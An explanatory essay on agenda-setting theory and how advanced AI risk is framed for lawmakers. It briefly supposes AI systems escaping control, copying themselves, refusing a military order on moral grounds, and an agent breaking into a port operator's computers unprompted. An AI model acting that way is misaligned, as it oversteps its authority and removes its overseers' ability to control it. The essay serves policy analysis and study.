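# How advanced AI risk is presented to policymakers, and what opens a policy window

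## How a risk reaches an official's agenda

The policy agenda is the short list of issues that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. Officials here include legislators and their staff, ministers, civil servants and the heads of agencies. Agenda setting is the process by which a few of the many issues that people want government to deal with get onto that list. Political scientists have studied this process for decades, mostly with cases from health, public administration and the environment. The risks of advanced AI are a newer issue. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, including systems that would outperform people at most tasks. People who worry about these risks want things that only officials can provide, such as laws, budgets and inspectors with legal powers.

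### What an official has to work with

A British member of parliament typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituency work. Members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have no dedicated staff. These figures come from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI who briefed the lawmakers in 2024 and 2025. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. Campaigners have a reason to find that lawmakers need briefing, so the estimate deserves some caution. But lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more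 curious about it than those who ignore the invitation, so familiarity among lawmakers overall could be even lower.

An office like this has nobody who can spend a week on a new subject. An advocate seeking attention for AI competes more with the office's other work than with people who disagree.

Advocates make two main claims. The first is that a person or a state could misuse a capable AI system to break into computer networks or to help make a weapon. The second is that people could lose control of an AI system, meaning that they could no longer direct, correct or shut it down while it was causing serious harm. Some advocates tie loss of control to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all fields, while others think that much less capable systems could cause it. Some officials have repeated both claims, though mentioning a risk in a speech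 is not enough to put it on the agenda. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that losing control of advanced systems "must be avoided at all costs".

Officials have limited time, and claims about advanced AI risk are often hard to prioritize over other issues. Specialists disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and there is no long series of past catastrophes to calculate a rate from, as there is for floods or road deaths. Because part of the harm lies in the future, officials who act must use up money and goodwill now for a benefit that may come under a successor and that nobody will see if the precaution works. It is also unclear which ministry is responsible. The health and security ministries would deal with a system that helps someone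 culture a virus, and the finance ministry and the police with one that breaks into a bank, while the ministry that knows most about AI may also have the task of attracting AI companies to the country. Each can reasonably think that another should act first. A proximate harm, meaning one that people already experience or expect soon (job loss, deepfakes, injury to children), more often has identifiable victims and a department that already handles such complaints.

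### How a frame works

An advocate can choose how to describe a risk to an official. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular reading of it. That reading can include a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news. Reporters treated civil wars abroad as the problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, judged them guilty of atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

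Suppose a campaigner has one page to describe AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. She might define the problem as companies releasing agents that their own engineers cannot reliably stop. She says this happens because engineers train these systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and so don't know in advance what the systems will do. Her moral judgement is that a company has no right to put the public at risk without asking, and her remedy is a regulator that demands proof of a working shutdown before release. If she changes the cause, the remedy changes too. Had she blamed careless customers who give agents too many permissions, the obvious answer would be training or liability for customers instead of a regulator.

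Entman allows for texts that lack some of the four parts, including those that diagnose a problem without prescribing a remedy. A bare warning that AI could end in disaster is one example. It may be true and memorable but still give a reader in a three-person office no next step.

The experiment Entman relies on most is by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told subjects that a disease would kill 600 people and offered two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so the expected number saved was also 200. Seventy-two percent chose the first. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time, only 22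 percent chose the first.

This result may not carry over to government. The subjects had two options and one description, whereas an official hears rival descriptions from companies, colleagues and campaigners, often in the same week. Entman accepts that people can supply their own facts and resist a frame, but he doubts that they do so often, because they are not well enough informed on most political matters. If he's right, framing should have more effect on AI than on income tax, about which every legislator already has views.

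He also explains why even a well-written case may fail. Readers notice and remember what fits ideas they already hold, so a text's frame may not influence them. Some remedies also fall outside the range of options under debate. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage presented the choice as war soon or sanctions now with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly discussed, and critics who proposed it got little coverage and so put no pressure on anyone. Advocates of halting AI development could be in the same position in some capitals.

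Entman calls a piece of information "salient" if an audience notices it, finds it meaningful or remembers it. Agenda research uses the term more broadly, for how much importance someone gives an issue relative to the others competing for attention. A frame can achieve the first kind of salience without the second, so a legislator may remember the campaigner's page perfectly and still rank AI below many other issues.

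Framing theory predicts that officials who get the same facts about AI under different frames will differ in which remedies they think sensible. If they didn't, or if the difference vanished once they had also heard a competing frame, the choice of frame would matter much less than advocates suppose. Frames affect lawmaking through the remedies they favor. Knaggård (2013), in *Framing the Problem*, argues that framing a condition in a particular way makes it possible to attach some policies to it and rules out others. Her argument adds to an older theory of how problems become linked to policies.

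### Three streams and a window

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out what is now called the multiple streams framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thought that policymaking often starts with a solution and then moves to a problem. As *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) summarises the theory, people inside and outside government develop ideas more or less independently of current problems, and then look for a problem to attach them to.

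Kingdon took much of this from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In that model, an organisation's members have no settled preferences on most questions and work out what they want as they go along. They come and go during a decision, none of them understands the whole process, and they are always short of time. They also face ambiguity, which in this literature means that people can think about the same circumstances in several ways. More data reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity. Herweg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which was at once a matter of public health, civil rights, economic policy and globalisation. AI is at least as ambiguous, and a minister can't learn from another benchmark result whether it is mainly a security question or an industrial one.

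Kingdon divided agenda-setting into three streams. The problem stream holds conditions that people might come to regard as problems. A condition becomes a problem when people accept that government ought to do something about it. Conditions usually get attention through a worsening indicator (such as unemployment or emissions), a crisis or accident, or feedback that an existing programme isn't working. Somebody has to interpret these signals. Knaggård later called such a person a "problem broker" if they frame a condition as a public problem and work to get policymakers to accept that framing, whether or not they have a solution to offer.

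In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. They circulate drafts, raise objections, combine some ideas and discard others. Kingdon called this process "softening up", and it can take years. Proposals have a better chance of surviving if they are technically feasible, affordable, consistent with the specialists' values and likely to win majority support. Softening up is a large part of what advocates call groundwork, which means informing officials, drafting proposals, building alliances and gaining trust before an opportunity comes.

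The politics stream consists of the government and parliament of the day, the parties, interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood, which is officials' perception of public opinion. This perception can influence them even when it is wrong.

A policy window is a limited period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics can be joined. According to Herweg and colleagues, it opens in the problem stream, when an indicator gets much worse or a crisis draws attention, or in the politics stream, when a government changes or the public mood shifts. It cannot open in the policy stream, so a better proposal is not enough on its own to open a window.

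Joining the streams is called coupling, and it is mostly done by a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that puts time and reputation into joining a problem to a proposal and getting the proposal adopted. When a problem has opened the window, the entrepreneur presents the proposal as the solution. When a new government has opened it, the entrepreneur presents the proposal as the kind of thing the government was elected to do and finds a problem for it afterwards. In later versions of the theory, the entrepreneur also needs an ally in an elected leadership position, usually the relevant minister, who will back the proposal and try to assemble a majority.

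Suppose a group of engineers and lawyers drafts a bill that would oblige AI companies to report serious failures to a regulator. They circulate it for three years. Small firms complain about the cost, so the drafters exempt them. A retired aviation investigator supplies a workable definition of "serious". A civil servant points out that two existing statutes overlap with the bill, so the drafters cut a third of it. This is softening up, and no minister pays attention while it happens. Then an AI system at a hospital group fails in a way that delays operations for a week, newspapers report that the company had known of the fault, and the health minister has to answer for it in parliament. The drafters reach her office on the second day with a bill that lawyers have already scrutinised. If she adopts it, they have coupled the streams. Had they arrived in the fifth week, she might have been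 dealing with a strike instead.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so people may have to produce solutions before policymakers are interested in them. They write that most policy windows close before anyone exploits them.

After a risk reaches the agenda, officials must still adopt a policy to address it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines adoption as officials selecting one idea among competing alternatives and formally making it public policy. Scholars who extend Kingdon's theory to this stage describe a second, "decision" window, in which a minister or other political ally trades concessions and bundles measures to get the votes. The bill may change considerably in the process.

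For AI, the theory predicts that warnings without a proposal will rarely lead to action, however many people believe them, and that when a window opens, officials will use proposals that already exist, including measures drafted for another purpose. Evidence against the theory would include AI laws regularly appearing with no preceding crisis, bad indicator, failed programme or change in politics, or groups with finished proposals doing no better during windows than groups without one. A single counterexample would not refute the theory, because it only claims that some outcomes become more likely.

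### Sudden events and long stability

Kingdon treated accidents and crises as one of several ways a problem gets noticed. Thomas Birkland devoted a book to them, *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's stricter definition requires that the event be relatively rare, that people can reasonably call it harmful or a sign of greater harms to come, that the harm fall on a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. The last condition matters because officials who learn of an event before the public does have time to prepare an explanation or to keep quiet.

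Birkland used congressional hearings and news coverage to compare how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected the agenda in the United States. An event's effect did not depend on its size alone. A community of scientists and engineers came to earthquake hearings with proposals for reducing future damage. Hurricanes had no such community in the period he studied, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Anyone can see oil on a beach, but after a nuclear accident the two sides could argue about whether it had harmed anybody.

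An AI failure might meet Birkland's definition or miss most of it. An intrusion resembles the nuclear cases more than the oil spills if a company discovers it months later, its victims are scattered over several countries, and people still disagree about whether a person or the system was to blame. His theory would predict hearings and bills after an AI event that is visible and concentrated, and more of them where an organised group is ready to explain the event and say what should be done. It would count against the theory if severe and visible AI accidents did not lead to more hearings, or if the response were just as large where nobody had organised.

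Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy changes so little most of the time. Their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) sets out a theory called punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. A legislature can attend to only a few issues at once and leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, agencies and interested companies. Such a group keeps control of its issue as long as most outsiders view the issue favourably, and critics who try to change the policy find that nobody else is interested. Occasionally the outsiders' view turns unfavourable, and courts, rival committees and state governments start to claim a say. Each newcomer attracts others, and policy can change a great deal in a few years.

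American nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s it stood for progress, and a single agency and a single congressional committee ran it with the industry. By the early 1970s critics had spread the view that it was dangerous and were challenging it in the courts and the states. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often remember as the cause, so someone looking only for a focusing event would have got the order wrong.

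Statistical evidence for the theory came later, from studies of government budgets. If governments responded to each new piece of information in proportion, and many independent pieces arrived each year, yearly percentage changes in spending should roughly follow a normal curve. In the US and other countries, Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues found far more tiny and very large changes than a normal curve would have, and fewer medium-sized ones. They attribute this pattern to friction. Rules and habits hold back a response until pressure has built up, and then the response comes all at once.

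For AI, this would mean that policy lags behind the evidence for a long time and then changes by more than the latest news seems to justify. Gradual adjustment, with rules and budgets growing a little each year roughly in step with measured risk, would count against the theory. However, one issue in one country gives too few data points to show the distribution of policy changes, and the theory doesn't predict when a break will come, so any quiet period is compatible with it. AI may also not fit the theory's starting conditions. The theory describes an established group losing control of an issue, and in many countries no such group has controlled AI policy for long. The stable element has perhaps been a wider habit of leaving software companies alone.

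The theories imply different uses for a limited budget. Kingdon's work favours funding the drafting of policy proposals. Birkland's favours building a group of people who can credibly interpret an accident within days, and Baumgartner and Jones's points to slowly changing how the public and rival institutions see the industry.

### Loose use and hindsight

Kingdon's vocabulary is easy to pick up, and many people who use it do little with the framework itself. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on the framework. Only 334 of these, about one in ten, had abstracts that explicitly claimed to apply, test or examine it. In 2016, Paul Cairney and Michael Jones complained that applications lacked rigour, and a review of earlier articles by Jones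 and other colleagues found that analysts who used the same words "do not all share the same definition" of the concepts. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who are among the theory's leading exponents, make a similar criticism in IPPA's *The Multiple Streams Framework*, their announcement of a panel at a public policy conference, which describes earlier applications as only cursory or confined to single elements.

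Even a careful researcher who starts from a law that passed and works backwards will always find a problem that people were talking about, a proposal (the law itself) and politics favourable enough to pass it. Calling the months before the vote a window therefore doesn't explain why the law passed. This method also misses windows that opened and closed without producing a law. Cairney and Zahariadis may well be right that these are the majority, but it isn't clear how anybody would count them.

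In hindsight, people also tend to credit the most dramatic event, such as Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance in the case of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A study by Nihit Goyal and colleagues, cited in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026), argues that concern about differing rules among member states had already put the subject on the agenda. On this account, Snowden's disclosures added public attention and helped at the later stage of coupling.

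Defenders of the framework have replied with falsifiable hypotheses. The central one is that a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. They also expect a problem broker to have more success the more an indicator worsens or the more harmful an event is, and a proposal that fails the tests of feasibility, cost and acceptability to have a much lower chance of reaching the agenda. Herweg and colleagues have also written hypotheses for autocracies, where people may have no free press through which to raise an alarm. They expect people there to be more willing to call a condition a problem if past government policy didn't cause it, or if the leader has delegated the subject to someone else who can take the blame.

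This is an improvement because a researcher can now define a window by what opened it (an election, a crash, a failed programme) without looking at what followed, and can then compare windows that led to something with windows that didn't. But critics have long doubted Kingdon's assumption that the three streams flow independently. Herweg and colleagues answer that independence is a conceptual device and that the streams need only flow as if they were independent, which makes the assumption impossible to test. The doubt is serious for AI, because leading AI companies are active in both the problem stream, where their heads have signed warnings about extinction, and the politics stream, where the firms lobby lawmakers about AI's benefits.

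The evidence also comes mainly from other fields. In DeLeo and colleagues' count, health made up 27 percent of applications, governance 25 percent and the environment 13 percent; technology was one of sixteen subjects that shared the last 19 percent. Most health problems have statistics and known treatments, and it is unclear how far findings about them apply to a risk whose size is disputed. An advocate can at least avoid the hindsight problem by writing down in advance a prediction that could prove wrong, such as that the next election will open a window for a particular bill and that a named minister will carry it.

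### When nobody has a finished proposal

Under Kingdon's theory, advocates of AI regulation need a worked-out proposal to make much use of a policy window, but it's hard to work one out for a danger that nobody has measured. Hemesath and Wenzelburger think that governments sometimes act anyway, and they have amended the theory to allow for it.

They start by separating two kinds of ambiguity. The familiar kind, which they call interpretative, comes from having too much information, when people read the same data in different ways and propose rival solutions. Epistemic ambiguity comes from having too little, when people don't yet know what to measure, let alone what would work. Their example is an imagined coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows whether the rise is temporary, what caused it or which districts are in danger, and officials have to use rules of thumb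 to decide what to study. Measurements then end the epistemic ambiguity but create interpretative ambiguity, as some residents want sea walls, some want limits on building, and others distrust the way the data were collected.

Softening up works poorly in the first situation because specialists who don't know how the danger works can't tell whether a measure is feasible or affordable, so they have no good way to weed out bad ideas. Under the standard theory, no policy should follow. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect much the same when nothing makes the issue salient. Politicians avoid a poorly understood subject because the risk of failure is high, and even a new government is unlikely to take it up. But if a focusing event occurs, or a trusted person makes the uncertainty itself frightening enough, politicians come under pressure to act. They then turn to what Hemesath and Wenzelburger call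 ad-hoc solutions, which are temporary measures based on a rule of thumb.

The most likely rule of thumb is the precautionary principle, which in its restrictive form means limiting something until evidence shows it poses no threat. Examples include the European moratorium on genetically modified organisms and the early regulation of nanotechnology. Other options are to guard against the worst case, to adopt a largely symbolic measure, or to copy what another country or field has done. Such measures tend to be broader than those that follow years of softening up. They are also easier to overturn, since a new finding may undercut the reasoning behind them.

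When officials have few facts to go on, they pay more attention to who is speaking. A problem broker with a strong reputation can then succeed with moral and emotional appeals that would fare worse against good data. Such a broker can also close a policy window, because whether officials act on a poorly understood event depends partly on whether the expert they call reassures them or recommends caution. An entrepreneur who relies on that expert's reputation to promote a proposal takes a risk, because the proposal may fail if the reputation suffers.

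If they are right, the case for groundwork changes a little. Officials could act after a shock without a finished AI bill, but the result may be cruder, and its content may depend on who could offer something quickly. Preparing would still be worthwhile, though a short list of measures borrowed from aviation or medicines might be more useful than a two-hundred-page statute that assumes facts nobody has. Their argument also casts doubt on a common hope among researchers that more evidence about AI will bring officials together. It could do that for a while, but on their account, every interest group can eventually use better data to argue its case, and sweeping measures become harder to pass.

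Hemesath and Wenzelburger acknowledge that their case is mainly argument and still needs testing. Their examples are illustrations, chosen because they fit the argument. Their amendment may also make the framework harder to refute, because the original theory can explain why officials adopt a finished proposal and the extension can explain why they adopt an improvised one. To address this, they propose measuring the kind of ambiguity independently of the outcome, through signs such as disagreement among experts, missing data, media references to uncertainty and the newness of the phenomenon. For AI, a researcher would need to do this before a law passes, and separately for misuse and loss of control. A computer intrusion leaves logs and a victim who can describe the damage, while specialists still disagree about what to measure for the permanent loss of control over a highly capable system.

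## The competing ways of presenting the risk, and which ones governments took up

When specialists can't agree on what to measure, people who talk to officials have a lot of freedom in how they describe the danger. Six frames are common in debates about advanced AI. Advocates may start from human extinction, harms that people already suffer, national security, competition between countries, or the safety rules for bridges, drugs and aircraft. Others regard AI as an important but ordinary technology and think that talk of catastrophe misdirects policy. Most speakers use more than one frame, sometimes in the same hearing, but each frame suggests a different remedy and would put a different part of government in charge.

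### Extinction, stated plainly

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months later Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that all three of that day's witnesses had signed it.

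In Entman's terms, the sentence contains a problem and a judgement about how much it matters, but no cause or remedy. That is probably why people who run AI companies and people who want to stop them could both sign it.

A few months later, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, supplied the missing parts in his *Written statement* to a Senate forum (Bourgon, 2023). He forecast that developers will soon build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Once engineers automate a task such as chess, the machine usually passes the best humans quickly and stays ahead, and he expects the same for scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power. Training produces trillions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so nobody can make sure that a system's goals match people's. Humans have driven many species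 extinct without hating them, because human goals conflicted with theirs. Bourgon thinks that smarter-than-human AI, built with today's understanding, would most likely drive humans extinct for the same reason.

He wants a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Governments and militaries would get no exemptions. In the meantime, companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report to the Commerce Department, which could stop a project in an emergency. No single department could carry out all of this. Commerce controls chip exports and diplomats negotiate coalitions, but only a president or prime minister could make the armed forces comply.

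The frame is of little use to an official dealing with complaints about systems already in use. Bourgon himself told the senators that present-day systems "do not pose an existential threat". The frame also relies on a disputed inference from the fact that nobody understands these systems to the conclusion that they would act against us. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that capable AI agents would tend to seek power. It argues that political interest, as seen in the UK's 2023 summit and a California bill, has outpaced the reasoning that should support it.

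Some advocates of this frame try to make it more accessible. In *How to discuss AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety advises campaigners to say "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and to talk about keeping AI under human control instead of "alignment". It also tells them to start from shared values and real incidents such as deepfake fraud, and to listen first, because someone worried about unemployment may really be worried about losing control over their life. A campaigner who followed this advice would start with one of the other frames and raise extinction later.

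### Harms that people already meet

Many scholars and civil rights groups want governments to deal with near-term harms first. Police have arrested the wrong person after a faulty face match, and hiring software has marked down women. Victims in these cases can testify, and authorities already have laws they could enforce. In this frame, people cause the harm. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of public debate about AI, cites an argument by Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the humans who drive the harm. The remedies are enforcement, compensation and limits on particular uses, and they are the responsibility of labour inspectors, consumer protection agencies, data protection authorities and the courts.

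Some people who hold this view also think that talk of extinction does damage. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out their reasoning. They argue that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, and lets companies steer the discussion towards the future. They conclude that it distracts from real harms. The paper questions whether extinction talk causes any of these effects. Executives are prominent in the debate, but so are many other people, and firms in other for-profit markets argue for self-regulation without mentioning extinction. Evidence is needed to settle whether attention to one kind of harm takes attention from the other.

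This frame leaves out any danger that has no victims yet. It also splits easily into separate complaints. At a House roundtable covered by Newsday, one member asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and another about pornographic images made from someone's likeness. A third feared that an AI system might refuse a lethal military order on moral grounds, and a fourth raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy consumption. Each concern is reasonable, but it's hard to see what single bill or ministry would deal with all of them.

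### National security

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing book for policymakers, uses a method that officials who deal with terrorism or foreign spies already apply to dangerous technology. In this method, risk depends on threat (who might attack and why), vulnerability (where systems could fail) and consequence (how bad the result would be). AI raises the threat by reducing the time, money and skill needed for a sophisticated computer intrusion. Russell gave the senators a biological example, an MIT exercise in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

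In this frame, the risk comes from a malicious person or state with a capable tool. The remedies include government testing for dangerous knowledge, protecting models from theft, export controls and stronger defences. Security agencies have staff with clearances and are used to preparing for unlikely disasters, which gives the frame a practical advantage over most others. It offers less guidance on AI systems that do harm without an enemy, or on the government's own use of AI. Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from checking whether the precautions work.

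*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) summarises securitisation, political scientists' theory of how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat. In this theory, a credible speaker has to present the issue as a threat, and then an audience, such as a legislature, has to accept that description and tolerate unusual measures.

### Economic and geopolitical competition

People who use the competition frame worry about what their own country would lose by coming second in AI, whereas security officials worry about what an enemy could do with it. They argue that the leading country will get the industry and the military advantage and will write the technical standards, while the others will depend on systems they can't shape. They blame falling behind on too few chips, power stations or engineers, or on too many rules. Commerce and industry ministries would be responsible for the problem, and their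 remedies would be research funding, data centres, training and lighter regulation.

In the United States, politicians of both parties use the race frame. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises it, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by innovating faster and to "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". It also quotes Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, who in 2023 called innovation "our north star". But Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that legislators use the stakes of the race to justify very different policies. A senator could argue from the same premise for fewer rules, tighter export controls, or safety standards that would make American products easier to trust.

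Critics dispute the premise that China is racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the actual race is between companies, most of them American. Even if the critics are right, the US and China could still be competing for markets and military advantage.

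The competition frame also leaves out dangers that the competitors share. Winning doesn't help if nobody can control the winning system. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, an account of one congressional hearing, includes a summary by Peter Wildeford that lists loss of control separately from the race with China. He cites a description of loss of control as a race of "humanity against time".

### Product safety

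Russell's own proposals mostly present AI instead as a product that needs safety regulation. He told the subcommittee that governments had regulated nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches reasonably successfully, and that food safety experts had assured him there were far more rules about sandwiches than about AI. In all these fields, providers have to show that a product meets stated safety criteria before selling it. Russell accepted that some providers might not be able to do this.

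This framing treats AI as a product that hasn't been shown to be safe, because nobody is required to show it. Russell asked for licences for providers, a new regulatory agency, and the removal of any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers or defames real people. He also wanted every provider to build in an effective way to shut down a system and any copies it had made. An official can support all of this without having a view on superintelligence. Most governments already have regulators that work this way, and the same rule could cover both a libellous chatbot and a system that is escaping human control.

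Russell concedes that the analogy is weak in one respect, because a bridge engineer can calculate a load, while nobody yet knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only those AI systems that threaten human existence. He calls his requirements necessary but not sufficient. Rules that apply at the point of sale could also come too late if a system causes damage while its developer is still testing it.

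### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the normal-technology position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, they reject treating AI as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity".

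The argument depends on how slowly technology spreads. After researchers discover a capability, companies have to turn it into products, and then hospitals, banks and armies have to reorganise their work around those products. This takes decades, and it takes longest where mistakes are dangerous, so people have time to notice failures and correct them. On this view, audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep AI under control even if nobody fully understands its inner workings. The main risks are familiar ones such as accidents, misuse and inequality. Existing regulators could do most of the work, and the main remedy is resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb failures and recover.

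Narayanan and Kapoor also think that presenting AI as a catastrophic risk misdirects policy. They argue that if governments restrict powerful models to a few approved developers because they fear superintelligence, and AI then turns out to be a normal technology, the restrictions will have concentrated power and left fewer people able to build defences.

The main question is how quickly the risks could arrive. An agent that can act over the internet by itself does not need institutions to reorganise first. If such agents became reliable quickly, there might not be the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for adjusting to the most serious risks, even if offices and hospitals changed slowly. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments track how fast AI spreads, how long it can work autonomously and how much it contributes to research and development. These indicators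 would help to distinguish a normal trajectory from a more abrupt one.

### One break-in, six requests

The Federation's booklet describes how people with different views of AI would respond to its use in cyber attacks. Those who think AI is mostly hype would call the concern overrated. Those who see AI as a normal technology would expect defences to spread over the next couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. Those who expect superintelligence would fear attacks beyond human control in the near future and ask for a revolutionary kind of regulation.

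The same exercise works for all six frames. Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a port operator's computers without being told to.

| Frame | What the break-in means | What an advocate would request |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Developers can't control what they build, and the next system will be more capable | A licence for, or a halt to, more capable systems, and an international agreement |
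| Proximate harms | A company has cost the port and its workers money | Compensation and enforcement of existing law |
| National security | A hostile state could do this on purpose | Government testing, protection of the model against theft, better defences at ports |
| Competition | A rival country will soon have the same capability | More computing power at home and tighter export controls |
| Product safety | The system is defective | A ban on its sale until the company shows that it can shut the system down |
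| Normal technology | Access controls failed at the company and the port | Narrower permissions, software repairs and incident reporting |

A minister could meet some of these requests together, for example by requiring incident reporting and paying for better defences at ports. Others conflict, since a government can't easily halt the development of more capable systems while hurrying to build them first. The Federation tries to find measures that make sense on any view of AI's future, such as better testing, more technical staff in government and plans for recovering from failures. It also suggests questions for officials to ask anyone proposing a policy, such as what evidence would change that person's mind and whether that evidence is likely to arrive before the policy window closes.

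### What US agencies wrote, 2016 to 2020

The most careful study of which frames a government used covers the years before chatbots became popular. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 documents that the US government had listed as its key strategic texts on AI. They came mostly from the executive branch and included strategies, technical reports and requests for information. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames they mentioned. He also calculated each label's share within each document so that long documents would not dominate the results.

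Schiff found that 40 of the 63 documents used the frame of innovation and economic growth most often, 12 used ethics most often and only 4 used geopolitics most often. Almost as many documents mentioned ethics (57) as innovation and economic growth (59), and 37 mentioned geopolitics.

The need to realise AI's benefits was the problem the documents discussed most. It is an unusual sort of problem, but it fits Kingdon's idea that solutions often come before problems. Together with workforce skills, system performance and security, it made up 44 percent of all mentions of problems. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values made up about 16 percent. The proposed solutions had a similar emphasis. Cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training made up 53 percent of them.

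Schiff also found that only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although newspapers had reported car crashes and wrongful arrests. Forty mentioned events such as technical advances, games won by AI or moves by rival powers. The public warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared.

Ethical language appeared more often in introductions and mission statements than in passages about what to do. Agencies also tended to value ethics as a way to encourage adoption of AI. The Commerce Department, for example, noted that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". Parts of the military were an exception and wrote about ethics at length.

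Schiff's possible explanations come partly from Kingdon's theory. Officials may have found some ethical proposals unacceptable, especially those that would redistribute wealth or power. They may have thought others technically infeasible, whereas privacy seemed to have engineering solutions. Agencies also keep to their usual work. The road safety agency can deal with the safety of a driverless car, but it has no means of reducing inequality.

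Schiff did all the coding himself, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have labelled the paragraphs the same way. A bigger limitation for advanced AI is that his three frames were innovation, ethics and geopolitics, with no separate one for extinction or loss of control. The study therefore shows that warnings by famous people left little trace, but not how much attention officials gave to those risks themselves.

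### Who led attention in Congress

For his second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used lists of keywords to decide which messages contained an ethical, economic or geopolitical frame, and a message could contain more than one.

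He then counted messages by week and estimated models of the form $C_t = a + bP_t + e_t$, where $C_t$ is the number of messages from Congress in week $t$ and $P_t$ is the number from the public. Because both numbers could rise for years for unrelated reasons, he let the error term $e_t$ follow an ARIMA process, a standard way to account for how a series depends on its own past.

When public messages rose by one standard deviation, Congress sent about 1.5 more messages on AI that week, 22 percent above its baseline of 6.7. The effect was 20 percent for messages with an economic frame. It was 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for geopolitical competition, but neither of these was statistically significant. Congress had only a tiny effect on the public. A second model, which included the newspaper and looked at effects over the following weeks, gave similar results. Public attention explained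 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

Schiff concludes that the public led lawmakers' attention to AI in general but had no special influence on their attention to ethics. The first claim is fairly well supported, though he warns against reading it as causal, because some outside event could have influenced both groups. The second is less certain because Congress sent only about two messages a week with an ethical frame, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. An estimate of 13 percent also isn't obviously different from one of 20. "The public" here means people who put #AI in their messages, who are probably keener on technology than most voters.

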